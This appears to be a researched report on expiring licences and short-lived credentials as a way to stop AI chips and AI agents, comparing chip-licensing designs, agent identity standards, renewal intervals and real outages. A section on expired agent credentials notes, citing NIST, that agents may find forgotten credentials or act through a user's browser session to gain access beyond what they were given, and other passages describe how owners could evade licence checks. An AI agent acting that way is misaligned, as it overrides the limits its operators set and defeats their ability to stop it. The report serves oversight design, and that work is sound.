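Each licence is a small signed file that contains one chip's ID, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

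1. **Issue.** The owner sends the regulator the IDs of its chips. If the regulator approves, it signs one or more licences for each chip. The chipmaker can deliver them, but Petrie would not let it decide who gets one, because it might approve customers to avoid bad publicity.
2. **Check.** When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory. It verifies the regulator's signature with a public key stored in the firmware, confirms that the licence is for this chip, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
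3. **Countdown.** The chip records the licence as used, adds the allowance to a meter and reduces the meter as it runs.
4. **Lapse.** When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it sends an error message and refuses all computation until the owner supplies one.

The chip never has to contact the regulator, so the design also works in data centres with no internet connection. The owner could request licences by email.

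Petrie suggests storing several licences on each chip so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt its work. But those spares also keep the chip running after the regulator has decided to stop it. Three spares of the example size would add about three weeks. Because the allowance is measured in cycles, the licences have no end date, and an owner who saved them and left the chips switched off could use them years later. Petrie proposes that before issuing more licences, the regulator demand signed evidence from each chip that it has used its earlier ones.

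Restarts can use up licences quickly. A chip loses the rest of its current allowance when the power goes off, so a power cut on the first day of a seven-day licence wastes six days on every chip in the building. To keep the allowance, the chip would need rewritable memory that its owner cannot tamper with.

Chips have little secure memory for recording which licences they have used. Petrie suggests using one-way fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence takes one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences, and restarts would use them up sooner. Licences that allow more use would make the fuses last longer, but the chip could also run for longer after the regulator decided to stop it. Alternatively, the chip could request permission each time it starts, including a random number in the request so that the owner can't reuse an old reply.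 It could then start only when the regulator's signing service was available.

A browser's user wants its certificate checks to work, but an AI chip's owner is the person the licence restricts, and may try to bypass the licensing check. The chip must therefore reject altered firmware and any older version that lacks the check. Petrie concedes that a check built into firmware would not withstand physical attacks on the hardware, but expects such attacks to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

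The protections against meter tampering can also cause accidental stops. The chip can compare several readings and discard its remaining allowance if they disagree, which a faulty sensor would also trigger. Petrie deals with accidental interruptions mainly through the spare licences and automated delivery, and has no separate procedure for a regulator that forgets to issue licences.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

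Petrie later proposed a more ambitious design, flexHEG, with Aarne and other colleagues in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The design would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor the first. The guarantee processor could certify, for example, that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules by blocking work that breaks them.

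FlexHEG uses renewal partly to keep the rules current, because owners might otherwise never install a rule they disliked. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a chip that stops unless its owner installs a firmware update every three months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one way this could work, in which each licence states the oldest firmware version the chip may use. The guarantee processor blocks the chip if its firmware is older than that, or if the chip has run for too long without a new licence. It measures the time with a secure clock or a cycle counter.

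With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would bring rules into force sooner but give operators more work. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. A high-security data centre could then receive licences automatically with no risk of secrets leaving by the same route.

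A regulator could also require an operating licence, either for all use of the chip or only for certain actions, such as very large training runs. It could then stop a developer by refusing to renew the licence. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block an order to stop, much as a thief can block news of a revocation.

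The power to issue licences could rest with one government or be shared among several. Petrie and Aarne describe a rule for firmware updates under which the chip accepts an update once k of n authorised parties have signed it. If licences followed the same rule, it would take n − k + 1 parties to stop the chips by withholding their signatures:

| Signatures needed from five governments | Governments that must withhold theirs to stop the chips |
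|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

The number of signatures required also determines how accidents affect the chips. If all five signatures are necessary, one government with a broken signing system can stop every chip. If one is enough, four of the five can fail without any effect, but a regulator that wants to stop a developer has to persuade all the others to withhold their signatures.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip without a current licence could fall back on a "baseline ruleset", a set of uses that nobody can revoke. These uses might include any work on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, or running particular models that the authorities have approved as safe. A missed renewal could then halt the training of a new model while approved models kept answering users' questions. They even imagine most of the chips that serve users running permanently without a licence.

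This would make accidental stops much less harmful, but it would also limit what a deliberate refusal to renew can achieve. Nobody could force owners to update the baseline, so a security flaw in it might remain for the life of the chip. The authorities might also discover too late that an approved model was dangerous.

Petrie and Aarne discuss accidental stops more than Petrie did in 2024. Their design goals include keeping false alarms rare, both when the processor checks the rules and when the enclosure checks for tampering. False tamper alarms matter more because the enclosure may respond by permanently disabling the chip, whereas a chip with a lapsed licence works again once it gets a new licence.

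Petrie and colleagues also suggest that rivals entering an agreement could each bind their chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and promise to renew well before it ends. If one party missed the renewal, the others would learn of it while the old commitment still held, and could ask whether it was a mistake.

### How far the chip designs have got

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept for offline licensing would take about three months and that chipmakers could deploy it within a year. Based on NVIDIA's public documentation, the H100 chip already seemed to have the necessary security features, but Petrie could not tell how much secure memory was free.

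FlexHEG was much further from use in 2025. There was a prototype that measured a chip's power consumption, but the enclosure, the guarantee processor and the software for checking rules were still proposed research projects. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. But they estimated that chips with flexHEG built in would not displace older ones in the most advanced AI development until 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chipmaker started work. To meet the 2027 goal, developers would have to adapt existing chips, which is faster but less secure.

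Other proposals describe licensing in less detail. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists offline licensing as a future option. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that AI chips should need periodic authorisation from the company that provides the computing power. That company would then be the issuer, and Petrie's warning about conflicts of interest is an argument against that. The stated goal is only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, with ordinary export controls still in place.

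US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export, which might include regular check-ins with a server to verify their location. Such a check-in can reveal that a chip has moved but still leave it running. It acts as a licence only if the chip must receive a reply to keep working. Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which a chip restricts itself when it can't confirm its location, and they point out that whoever runs the servers could disable a chip by not answering it.

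### Short-lived credentials for AI agents

An AI agent uses a language model to decide what to do and then acts through other systems, for example by sending emails or changing a database. Many people share their own passwords with agents or give them a permanent key. *Back to the Future*, from the US standards institute NIST, warns against both. People often leave permanent keys in settings files and logs, and anyone who finds one can use it. Many agents exist only briefly, and NIST wants their credentials to be equally short-lived.

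South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, describes the parts of a better arrangement. Suppose a company uses them to give an invoice-processing agent a credential that lasts 15 minutes:

1. An administrator registers the agent in the company's identity system, with a named owner and a list of what it may do.
2. When the agent starts, an identity service checks where it is running and which software it is, then issues a credential in the agent's own name. SPIFFE, an existing standard for identifying programs, works in this way.
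3. The agent exchanges this credential for an access token that names both the agent and the employee it works for, so the logs show which of them acted.
4. A gateway in front of the accounting system checks the token and the agent's permissions at every request.
5. The agent's software renews the credential and the token every ten minutes.
6. To stop the agent, the administrator deletes its registration. The next renewal fails, and the gateway refuses the agent's requests within 15 minutes at most.

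Nobody has to approve each renewal, so the agent keeps its access until somebody acts to remove it. The chip designs can work the same way if the regulator's software issues licences automatically. The system stops by default only if a person has to approve the renewal or the software checks a condition that can fail, such as a recent safety test.

South doesn't recommend a particular lifetime, and argues that time limits alone suit fast agents poorly. An agent that sends 20 requests a second can send 18,000 in 15 minutes. South suggests also limiting the number of operations, so that an agent with a credential for 500 operations has to ask again after 500, however fast it works. This resembles Petrie's allowance of clock cycles. The operations need to be counted carefully, because two gateways that don't share a count would each allow 500.

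Agents can also pass work to other agents. With some kinds of token, an agent can make a more restricted copy for a helper without contacting the issuer. South considers revocation largely unsolved here, because a cancellation may never reach copies the issuer doesn't know about. Those copies still expire no later than the original, because an agent can only add restrictions when it makes a copy.

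### Tasks that outlast the credential

South discusses accidental stops mainly as a problem of long tasks. In one example, a manager has an agent set up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over several days or weeks. A token tied to the manager's sign-in session would expire long before the agent finished. South therefore wants the agent to have its own durable identity, so that it can keep obtaining access without the manager.

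If an agent has a durable identity, its registration becomes the long-lived credential. An attacker who takes over the agent can keep renewing its tokens for weeks, and cancelling the current token achieves little because the agent can get another. South proposes deleting the agent's identity in every connected system at once.

Some steps still need a person's approval, such as a signing bonus above the usual limit. South suggests a standard called CIBA, which sends the request to the person's phone while the agent continues with other work. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, objects that this cannot keep up with the number of requests from autonomous agents. NIST worries that people who receive too many requests will approve them without reading them. Both objections are strong against asking a person to approve a renewal every 15 minutes, but much weaker against asking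 once a week.

### What an expired agent credential leaves running

When an agent's credential expires, the agent loses access to the services that check it. But the model still runs on its provider's servers, and the agent's program can keep sending it questions, making plans and changing files on its own machine. Payments the agent has already scheduled will go out unless someone cancels them.

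The agent may also be able to gain access without the expiring credential. South notes that agents that operate a web browser act through the user's session and bypass the controls on ordinary program access. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. An operator who relies on expiry therefore has to remove every other password and key the agent can reach, including those in files it can read.

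The operator could also make the agent's access to the model depend on a short-lived credential. Once the credential expired, the agent could no longer use that model to choose actions. The model would still serve other customers unless somebody shut down the provider's service or the chips it runs on.

By contrast, an expired chip licence stops every model on the chip, but copies of those models can still run on chips that need no licence. Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting models so that they run only on approved flexHEG devices. Encrypting models this way would not restrict copies that had already left those devices unencrypted.

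Agent credentials have one important advantage over chip licences. The services that check them usually belong to someone other than the agent, so the agent can't open up the gateway and alter the check. A gateway can also receive an order to cut off the agent immediately, and South describes standards for sending one. Expiry is then a backup in case the order doesn't arrive.

### Standards for agents in 2026

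Much of the technology for short-lived agent credentials already exists, and standards bodies are working out how to combine it. NIST opened a project in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper asks how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, but does not propose how long those keys should last. The project covers agents inside a company or agency and leaves out those from untrusted outside sources.

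The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST plans to build a demonstration and publish a practical guide.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the main internet standards, is working on a more specific document, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). It applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing a new protocol. People from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and the sign-in company Okta helped write it. According to API Evangelist's summary of the same name, each agent has one identifier, and the issuer grants it short-lived certificates or tokens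 after checking evidence about the agent.

An IETF working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. The group will develop the text, which may still change a great deal before it becomes a standard. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found that the proposal left important security questions unresolved.

### The designs compared

| | Offline licensing | FlexHEG | Short-lived agent credentials |
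|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A regulator | One government or several together, depending on the agreement | The identity system of the company that runs the agent or provides the service |
| Checker | The AI chip's firmware | A guarantee processor sealed in with the chip | The service that the agent wants to use, or a gateway in front of it |
| Lifetime | An allowance of computing; the example lasts about a week of constant use | Three months, as an example | Short, with no agreed figure; possibly a limit on operations as well |
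| What stops at expiry | All computation on the chip | All computation, or everything outside the baseline ruleset | The agent's access to services that check the credential |
| What can continue | Copies of the model on chips that need no licence | Uses in the baseline ruleset, and unprotected copies elsewhere | The model, the agent's program and any access through other credentials |
| Discussion of accidental stops | Brief: spare licences and automated delivery | More: rare false alarms, one-way delivery of licences and a baseline ruleset | Mainly long tasks that outlast their tokens |
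| Stage reached | Detailed design, published in 2024 | Research plan with an early prototype in 2025 | Existing technology, with guidance and an IETF draft in progress in late 2026 |

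## Setting the renewal interval for an AI service

The lifetimes in these designs, such as a week for a chip licence or 15 minutes for an agent's credential, are only examples. An operator choosing a real lifetime has to compare how long a failed renewal takes to fix with how quickly the service must stop after someone refuses a renewal.

### Licences of an hour, a day and a month

Suppose an AI service may run only while it has a current licence. Each licence lasts 24 hours, and the service fetches a new one every eight hours. It gets one at 08:00 on Monday and tries again at 16:00. If the second attempt fails, the first licence still has 16 hours left, so the service keeps running through any issuer outage of up to 16 hours. If the issuer decides to stop renewing the licence, the service stops 16 to 24 hours later.

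In 2018, O2 took almost 23 hours to restore its network fully. If the issuer failed for 23 hours starting just before the 16:00 renewal on Monday, the service would be down for about seven hours on Tuesday, from 08:00 to 15:00. If it failed just after that renewal, it would recover an hour before the licence ran out, and users would notice nothing. On average, the service would be down for about three hours.

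This assumes that someone starts the repair when the issuer fails. If nobody notices the failure until the service stops, users are without the service for the whole repair. The operator therefore needs an alarm that goes off at the first failed renewal.

The same calculation for a shorter and a longer licence, each renewed after a third of its lifetime, gives:

| Licence | Renewed every | Issuer failure it always survives | Stops after a refusal | Downtime if the issuer fails for 23 hours |
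|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 to 60 minutes | 22 hours to 22 hours 20 minutes |
| 24 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 16 to 24 hours | None to 7 hours |
| 30 days | 10 days | 20 days | 20 to 30 days | None |

The lifetimes and intervals are assumed. So is the 23-hour failure, since O2's fault was in a mobile network and not at an issuer.

With the one-hour licence, people can stop a dangerous service within an hour, but a failure as short as OpenAI's 64-minute sign-in outage could take the service down for 24 minutes. With the 30-day licence, the service would keep running through a failure as long as the three-day Microsoft 365 outage of 2026. However, an agent that makes 20 requests a second could make about 52 million more in the 30 days after someone decided to stop it.

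Even 30-day licences would all have expired during the US government shutdown of 2018 and 2019 if the issuer had been one of the agencies that closed, because the shutdown lasted 35 days.

Renewing the 24-hour licence every hour instead of every eight would barely cover a 23-hour failure. The longest delay in stopping the service would still be 24 hours, but the average would rise from 20 hours to 23.5. This is worthwhile if software does the renewing, but nobody can seriously review an AI system every hour.

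### Weekly approval by a person

Suppose an issuer has licensed 500 separate installations of AI systems, and a person has to approve each one every week. That makes 26,000 approvals a year. If staff miss 0.1% of them, there are 26 accidental stops, or one every two weeks.

All three inputs are assumptions. The miss rate is the least certain, because no one has measured it for approvals of this kind. The rough estimate for company certificates was 0.04%, and at that rate the service would stop about ten times a year. But certificate renewals are simpler, and software already handles many of them.

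The workload depends on what the reviewer has to do. At ten minutes each, 26,000 approvals take about 4,300 hours a year, the work of two or three full-time employees. Ten minutes is long enough to confirm that last week's test results still apply. An hour per approval would take more than 14 employees, and an hour is still short for judging whether a complex system is safe.

An average also doesn't show the days when many requests arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo operates about 1,000 driverless taxis. The cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and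 added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars quoted by Fortune (2025), called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software.

A licence issuer could face a similar rush if someone found a flaw in a model that all 500 deployments used. Rechecking them at ten minutes each would take 83 hours, or a full working day for ten people.

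The operator can reduce accidental stops by separating the approval from the licence. A person approves each deployment weekly, and software issues 24-hour licences every eight hours while that approval is current. If the reviewer withdraws the approval on Wednesday, the service stops within 24 hours instead of running until the end of the week. If the reviewer forgets to renew it, staff have at least 16 hours after the approval lapses to ask why before the service stops. If a second reviewer caught 95% of the missed approvals, the 26 accidental stops a year would fall to one or two. But if all the reviewers disappeared just after approving a system, it could run for eight more days.

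### Where the comparison with certificates breaks down

AI licences could fail in most of the ways that certificates do, for example because nobody knows the end date or because nobody installs the new copy.

Let's Encrypt's software can check within seconds who controls a domain, but renewing an AI licence is meant to depend on a person's judgement about whether the system is still safe. If the reviewer needs two more days to decide, the licence expires and the service stops, even though nobody has found anything wrong with it. The reviewer will be tempted to approve the renewal and finish the investigation later. The issuer could instead allow one 48-hour extension per investigation, with the unresolved question written down.

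One AI issuer may also serve many systems, so its mistakes could stop them all at once. Google had an outage of this kind in Service Control, the program that checks whether requests to its cloud services are allowed. According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), Google added a new check on 29 May 2025 and rolled it out region by region. The new code lacked proper error handling, but it caused no problems during the rollout because the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, which came on 12 June.

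Google had introduced the code gradually, but this gave no protection because it distributed the faulty policy data worldwide. According to ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, services that relied on Google's cloud could not get authorisation. Cybersecurity News reported that the outage affected more than 60 products, including Vertex AI, which companies use to run AI models. The outage lasted three hours, according to a Google notice reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. Google bypassed the check and most regions recovered within two hours, but an overloaded policy database delayed recovery in one region.

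A system with a 24-hour licence would have kept running through a three-hour failure at the issuer. But the licence would give no protection if the issuer wrongly marked every system as refused and nobody noticed for a day. Websites are less exposed to a single mistake because they use many issuers and their certificates expire on different days. An AI issuer can get part of that benefit by staggering renewals. If 500 deployments renew at different times, an issuer failure stops the first after 16 hours and then about 60 an hour, so when the first one stops, staff still have time to keep most of the others running.

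An AI system may also be in the middle of a task when its licence expires. An agent might have cancelled one flight without booking the next. A company training a model would lose any progress since it last saved a copy. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo completed most active trips, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The cars could do this because they still worked. If an expired licence had cut all power to their wheels in traffic, stopping would have been dangerous.

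### What AI outages have cost

AI services already have frequent outages. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) counts 709 outages at 17 AI companies from January 2025 to October 2026, including only those that affected software developers and lasted between one hour and a day. They totalled 2,586.5 hours, or about 3.6 hours each. OpenAI had 175 of them, totalling 887 hours, and Anthropic had 303, totalling 838 hours. At least one of the 17 companies had an outage in about one hour out of seven. The companies gave no cause in 95% of their reports, so the number of outages caused by expired credentials is unknown.

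How much an outage harms users depends on whether they need the AI at that moment. Wu measured the effect of outages on programs that trade automatically on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, a third fewer accounts than usual released a new trading program. The number was again a third below usual two days later, and then appeared to recover. Over four days the drop was about 15%, with an uncertainty range from almost nothing to 31%.

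Meanwhile, the programs already in use kept making the most common kind of trade at 99% of the normal rate. They have to decide within milliseconds, so they can't wait several seconds for a language model. The evidence is indirect because the blockchain doesn't record who uses AI. But the same accounts released other kinds of program at about their usual rate, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation.

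An earlier interruption, Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, seems to have done less harm. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study of the ban that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work on GitHub. However, programmers relied on AI much less in 2023, and *Beyond Code* notes that the study covered only a short period.

Users can often switch to another AI service, but not if several fail together. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to go down at once. According to Tiwari (2026) in *Global AI Blackout*, US users sent more than 35,000 reports about ChatGPT alone.

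Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the causes the companies gave. OpenAI had a 34-minute routing error, then a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, had an outage at its Memphis computing centre that also affected other companies using the centre. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. If all three companies needed licences from the same issuer, a customer who paid for two services as a precaution could lose both whenever that issuer failed.

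Deliberately ending the use of an AI service can also be hard. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. According to the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the federal personnel office blocked access immediately. The health department was also disabling Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to identify what depended on it and look for alternatives. The Pentagon got up to six months to phase it out, whereas a 24-hour licence would have given it at most a day.

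### The case for accepting some accidental stops

Supporters of a safe default can point out that accidental stops would add little to the outages users already put up with. If each of the 26 stops lasted 3.6 hours, like Wu's average outage, the 500 deployments would lose about 95 hours a year in total, or 11 minutes each.

Their main argument is that a service comes back after a missed renewal, whereas people may be unable to reverse the harm from an AI system they couldn't stop. If each accidental stop costs $100,000, 26 a year would cost $2.6 million. The arrangement would then pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by about 1 in 3,800. These figures are also assumed, but they show that a small reduction in a very large risk could justify quite frequent accidents.

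Opponents have two good replies. The calculation treats the stops as independent, but a failure at a shared issuer could stop all 500 deployments on the same day, including those that customers keep as backups for each other. It also includes benefits that a simpler measure might provide without a licence. A company can stop a model on its own servers by switching them off, so a licence helps only when the people who want to stop the system can't reach it or can't act.

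Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The district court in California later accepted, on evidence the government had not rebutted, that the company can't access, change or shut down those models. If Anthropic found a dangerous fault in one of them, it could only ask the Pentagon to stop using it. A supporter of a licence would see this as the strongest reason for one.

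In a memo of 2 March 2026, the Pentagon warned of the opposite danger, that Anthropic might try to disable the model during military operations. The court found that the company had no means of doing so, but the Pentagon would have been right to worry if Anthropic had been issuing licences for the model. A customer that can't tolerate an interruption has good reason to refuse any system that needs someone else's permission to run. Supporters of licensing would have to offer such a customer a different issuer or a much longer licence.

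### NVIDIA's objection to kill switches

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, made the best-known case against such controls in August 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in way to disable chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company points out that its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems. It argues that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single weakness can shut down a system, whereas a kill switch creates a single point of failure.

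NVIDIA also cites the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and NVIDIA argues that its mere existence undermined trust. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. It says it supports monitoring and repair software that customers know about and agree to.

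NVIDIA has an obvious commercial interest, because foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could disable, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A buyer in another country would depend on a foreign regulator every week for the life of the chips.

Parts of the objection apply less well to expiring licences. NVIDIA mainly objects to controls that work remotely without the user's knowledge or consent, and an owner would know about a licence before buying the chip. A hacker who took over a remote kill switch could disable chips in seconds, whereas one who stole a licence issuer's signing key could issue extra licences, which would defeat the control but keep the chips running. To stop the chips, the hacker would have to keep the issuer out of action for longer than the repair margin, 16 hours in the example. The best-known flaw in the Clipper Chip likewise let users escape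 the government's control, so it is better evidence that licences would be easy to evade than that hackers would use them to stop chips.

NVIDIA could reply that a hostile government could easily keep an issuer offline for more than 16 hours. An intruder could also alter the issuer's records so that it refused everyone, and this might go unnoticed until the first chips stopped. The licence-checking code could also have a fault, like the code in Google's Service Control. These replies are strong against short licences from a single issuer and weaker against a 30-day licence, but a 30-day licence is of little use in an emergency. The sensible answer for scanners and radar is to exempt their chips, as the "baseline ruleset" of Petrie and colleagues would allow.

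Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that the Chip Security Act, the US bill most closely connected with this dispute, would require exported AI chips to verify their location, and that some critics feared this could lead to more intrusive controls. The bill did not require a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill and claims that it explicitly forbids kill switches. But the text it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring them, so a chipmaker could still add one, and a later law could still require one.

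### Refusal as a way to punish an operator

The parking-brake comparison also concerns the issuer's power over the company. An issuer that can stop a company by not renewing its credentials can threaten it without giving an order or a reason.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best available evidence on this point, although it did not involve licences. The California court ruled on 27 August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The court relied on what officials had written, including public posts and a four-page memo. An official who quietly let a licence expire would leave much less evidence.

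Judges don't always agree with Anthropic. In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion under a different law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with one judge dissenting. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. It accepted that a dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

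Courts work too slowly to protect companies that depend on short licences. Six months passed between the first orders against Anthropic and the final ruling in California, though the company had won a temporary pause there by April. If an issuer refused to renew a company's 24-hour licence, the company's service would stop before a judge had reviewed the case.

Supporters can answer that governments have other ways to harm a company, as the orders against Anthropic showed. Supporters can also make abuse harder by requiring the issuer to record every refusal with a reason and the name of the person responsible. If the issuer recorded neither an approval nor a refusal, a duty officer from another body would contact the issuer and could grant one more day. If the duty officer also failed to act, the service would still stop, so the default would remain safe.

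This works fairly well against careless silence and deliberate silence disguised as carelessness. It does little against an issuer willing to write down a false reason. To guard against that, the operator needs a fast appeal and an issuer that its opponents don't control.

### Who may lengthen the licence

After the first costly lapse, the operator would probably ask for a longer licence, and its customers would support the request. The issuer's staff might too, having worked through the night and taken the blame.

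Waymo and Google each set out to relax a check after their outages. Waymo had introduced its confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars. After the power cut, it announced that it was adapting them to its larger fleet and giving the cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross unlit junctions more decisively. Google planned to rebuild Service Control so that it "fails open", letting requests through even when a check has broken down, according to a copy of its report on the status page of the software company Ventrata.

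Google's change is reasonable for a program that checks quotas, where the worst result is usually that a customer uses too much. An AI licence that failed open would be nearly useless, since anyone who wanted to keep a system running after its renewal was refused would only have to break the check. Waymo's change is harder to judge, because stalled cars can be dangerous, but a car that asks for help less often gives people fewer chances to correct it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stalled cars could block rescue workers after an earthquake.

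As with certificates, a body accountable for the harm from stopping too late should decide whether to lengthen an AI licence, and any extension should be public and have an end date. The operator should supply evidence of the harm the outage would cause and show that earlier renewal would not solve the problem.

A body that doesn't bear the consequences of outages can more easily keep a maximum lifetime in place. Browser makers could limit certificate lifetimes partly because visitors usually blame the website when a certificate expires, and partly because websites have no use for certificates that browsers reject. An AI regulator would have less power to enforce a limit. Operators might move to another country or use chips that need no licence. The government may also be a large customer, as the Pentagon was of Anthropic, so the minister who could overrule the regulator might also be responsible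 for the systems that had stopped.

An independent regulator may set the maximum renewal interval too short because outages don't affect it. The resulting accidental outages would weaken support for the whole scheme, so the regulator should have to publish their number and length alongside the reasons for its limit.

A maximum renewal interval would probably remain in place after minor outages caused by expired licences. It would be much less likely to remain after an outage that stopped a hospital or an army, unless changing it took time. The chip's firmware could slow such a change by rejecting any licence longer than seven days, whoever had signed it, and accepting a new limit only with signatures from several bodies. Any spare licences stored on the chip would have to count towards the limit.

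### Four safeguards compared

Using several issuers can greatly reduce accidental stops if their failures are independent. Suppose three reviewers from different bodies consider each weekly renewal, any two approvals are enough, and each reviewer misses 0.1% of renewals. An accidental stop would then require two reviewers to miss the same renewal, which would happen about once in 13 years across all 500 deployments, compared with 26 times a year with a single reviewer. If there were only two reviewers and both had to approve, there would be about 52 accidental stops a year.

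Real issuers would not be fully independent. In Wu's data, 27% of the AI outages with a stated cause came from a cloud provider that the AI company depended on, so three issuers on the same cloud could fail together. The three reviewers would also have to consider 78,000 requests a year between them, and stopping the service deliberately would require two of them to refuse.

A staged stop makes each lapse less harmful. For example, in the last four hours of a 24-hour licence, the service could refuse new tasks, finish or save current ones and tell users when it will stop. These stages come before the licence expires, so they don't delay a deliberate stop as a grace period would, but they use up part of the repair margin. With hourly renewal, a 23-hour failure of the issuer would block new tasks for up to four hours but would not stop the service completely.

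| Safeguard | Effect on accidental stops | Effect on a deliberate stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum lifetime | Does not prevent them, and may cause more if it is too short | Keeps the delay from growing | Political pressure after a serious lapse |
| Several issuers, any two of three | Makes them rare if failures are independent | Two issuers have to refuse | Shared suppliers, and three times the reviewing |
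| Staged stop | Same number, but less damage | No extra delay if the stages fit within the licence | The operator's software has to carry out the stages correctly |
| Rehearsed lapse | Finds faults and shortens repairs | Tests whether refusal really stops the system | Short planned outages |

Of these measures, only a fixed maximum licence length protects against licences growing longer over time, so it belongs in any scheme meant for emergencies. It works best with a staged stop, which adds little burden. Using several issuers makes most sense where an issuer might abuse its power or where many services depend on the same approval.

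Rehearsals are necessary whichever other options the operator chooses. Google's faulty code sat unused for two weeks because nothing in the rollout triggered it, and an issuer's procedure for refusing a licence could sit unused for years. Each quarter, the issuer could refuse to renew the licences of ten of the 500 deployments for an hour, at a time their users have agreed to, and check that all ten stop and that no copy keeps running elsewhere. Staff should practise the recovery without using the issuer's own status page. In June 2025 Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had disabled the system for posting it. Some customers' monitoring, which ran on Google's cloud, also failed.
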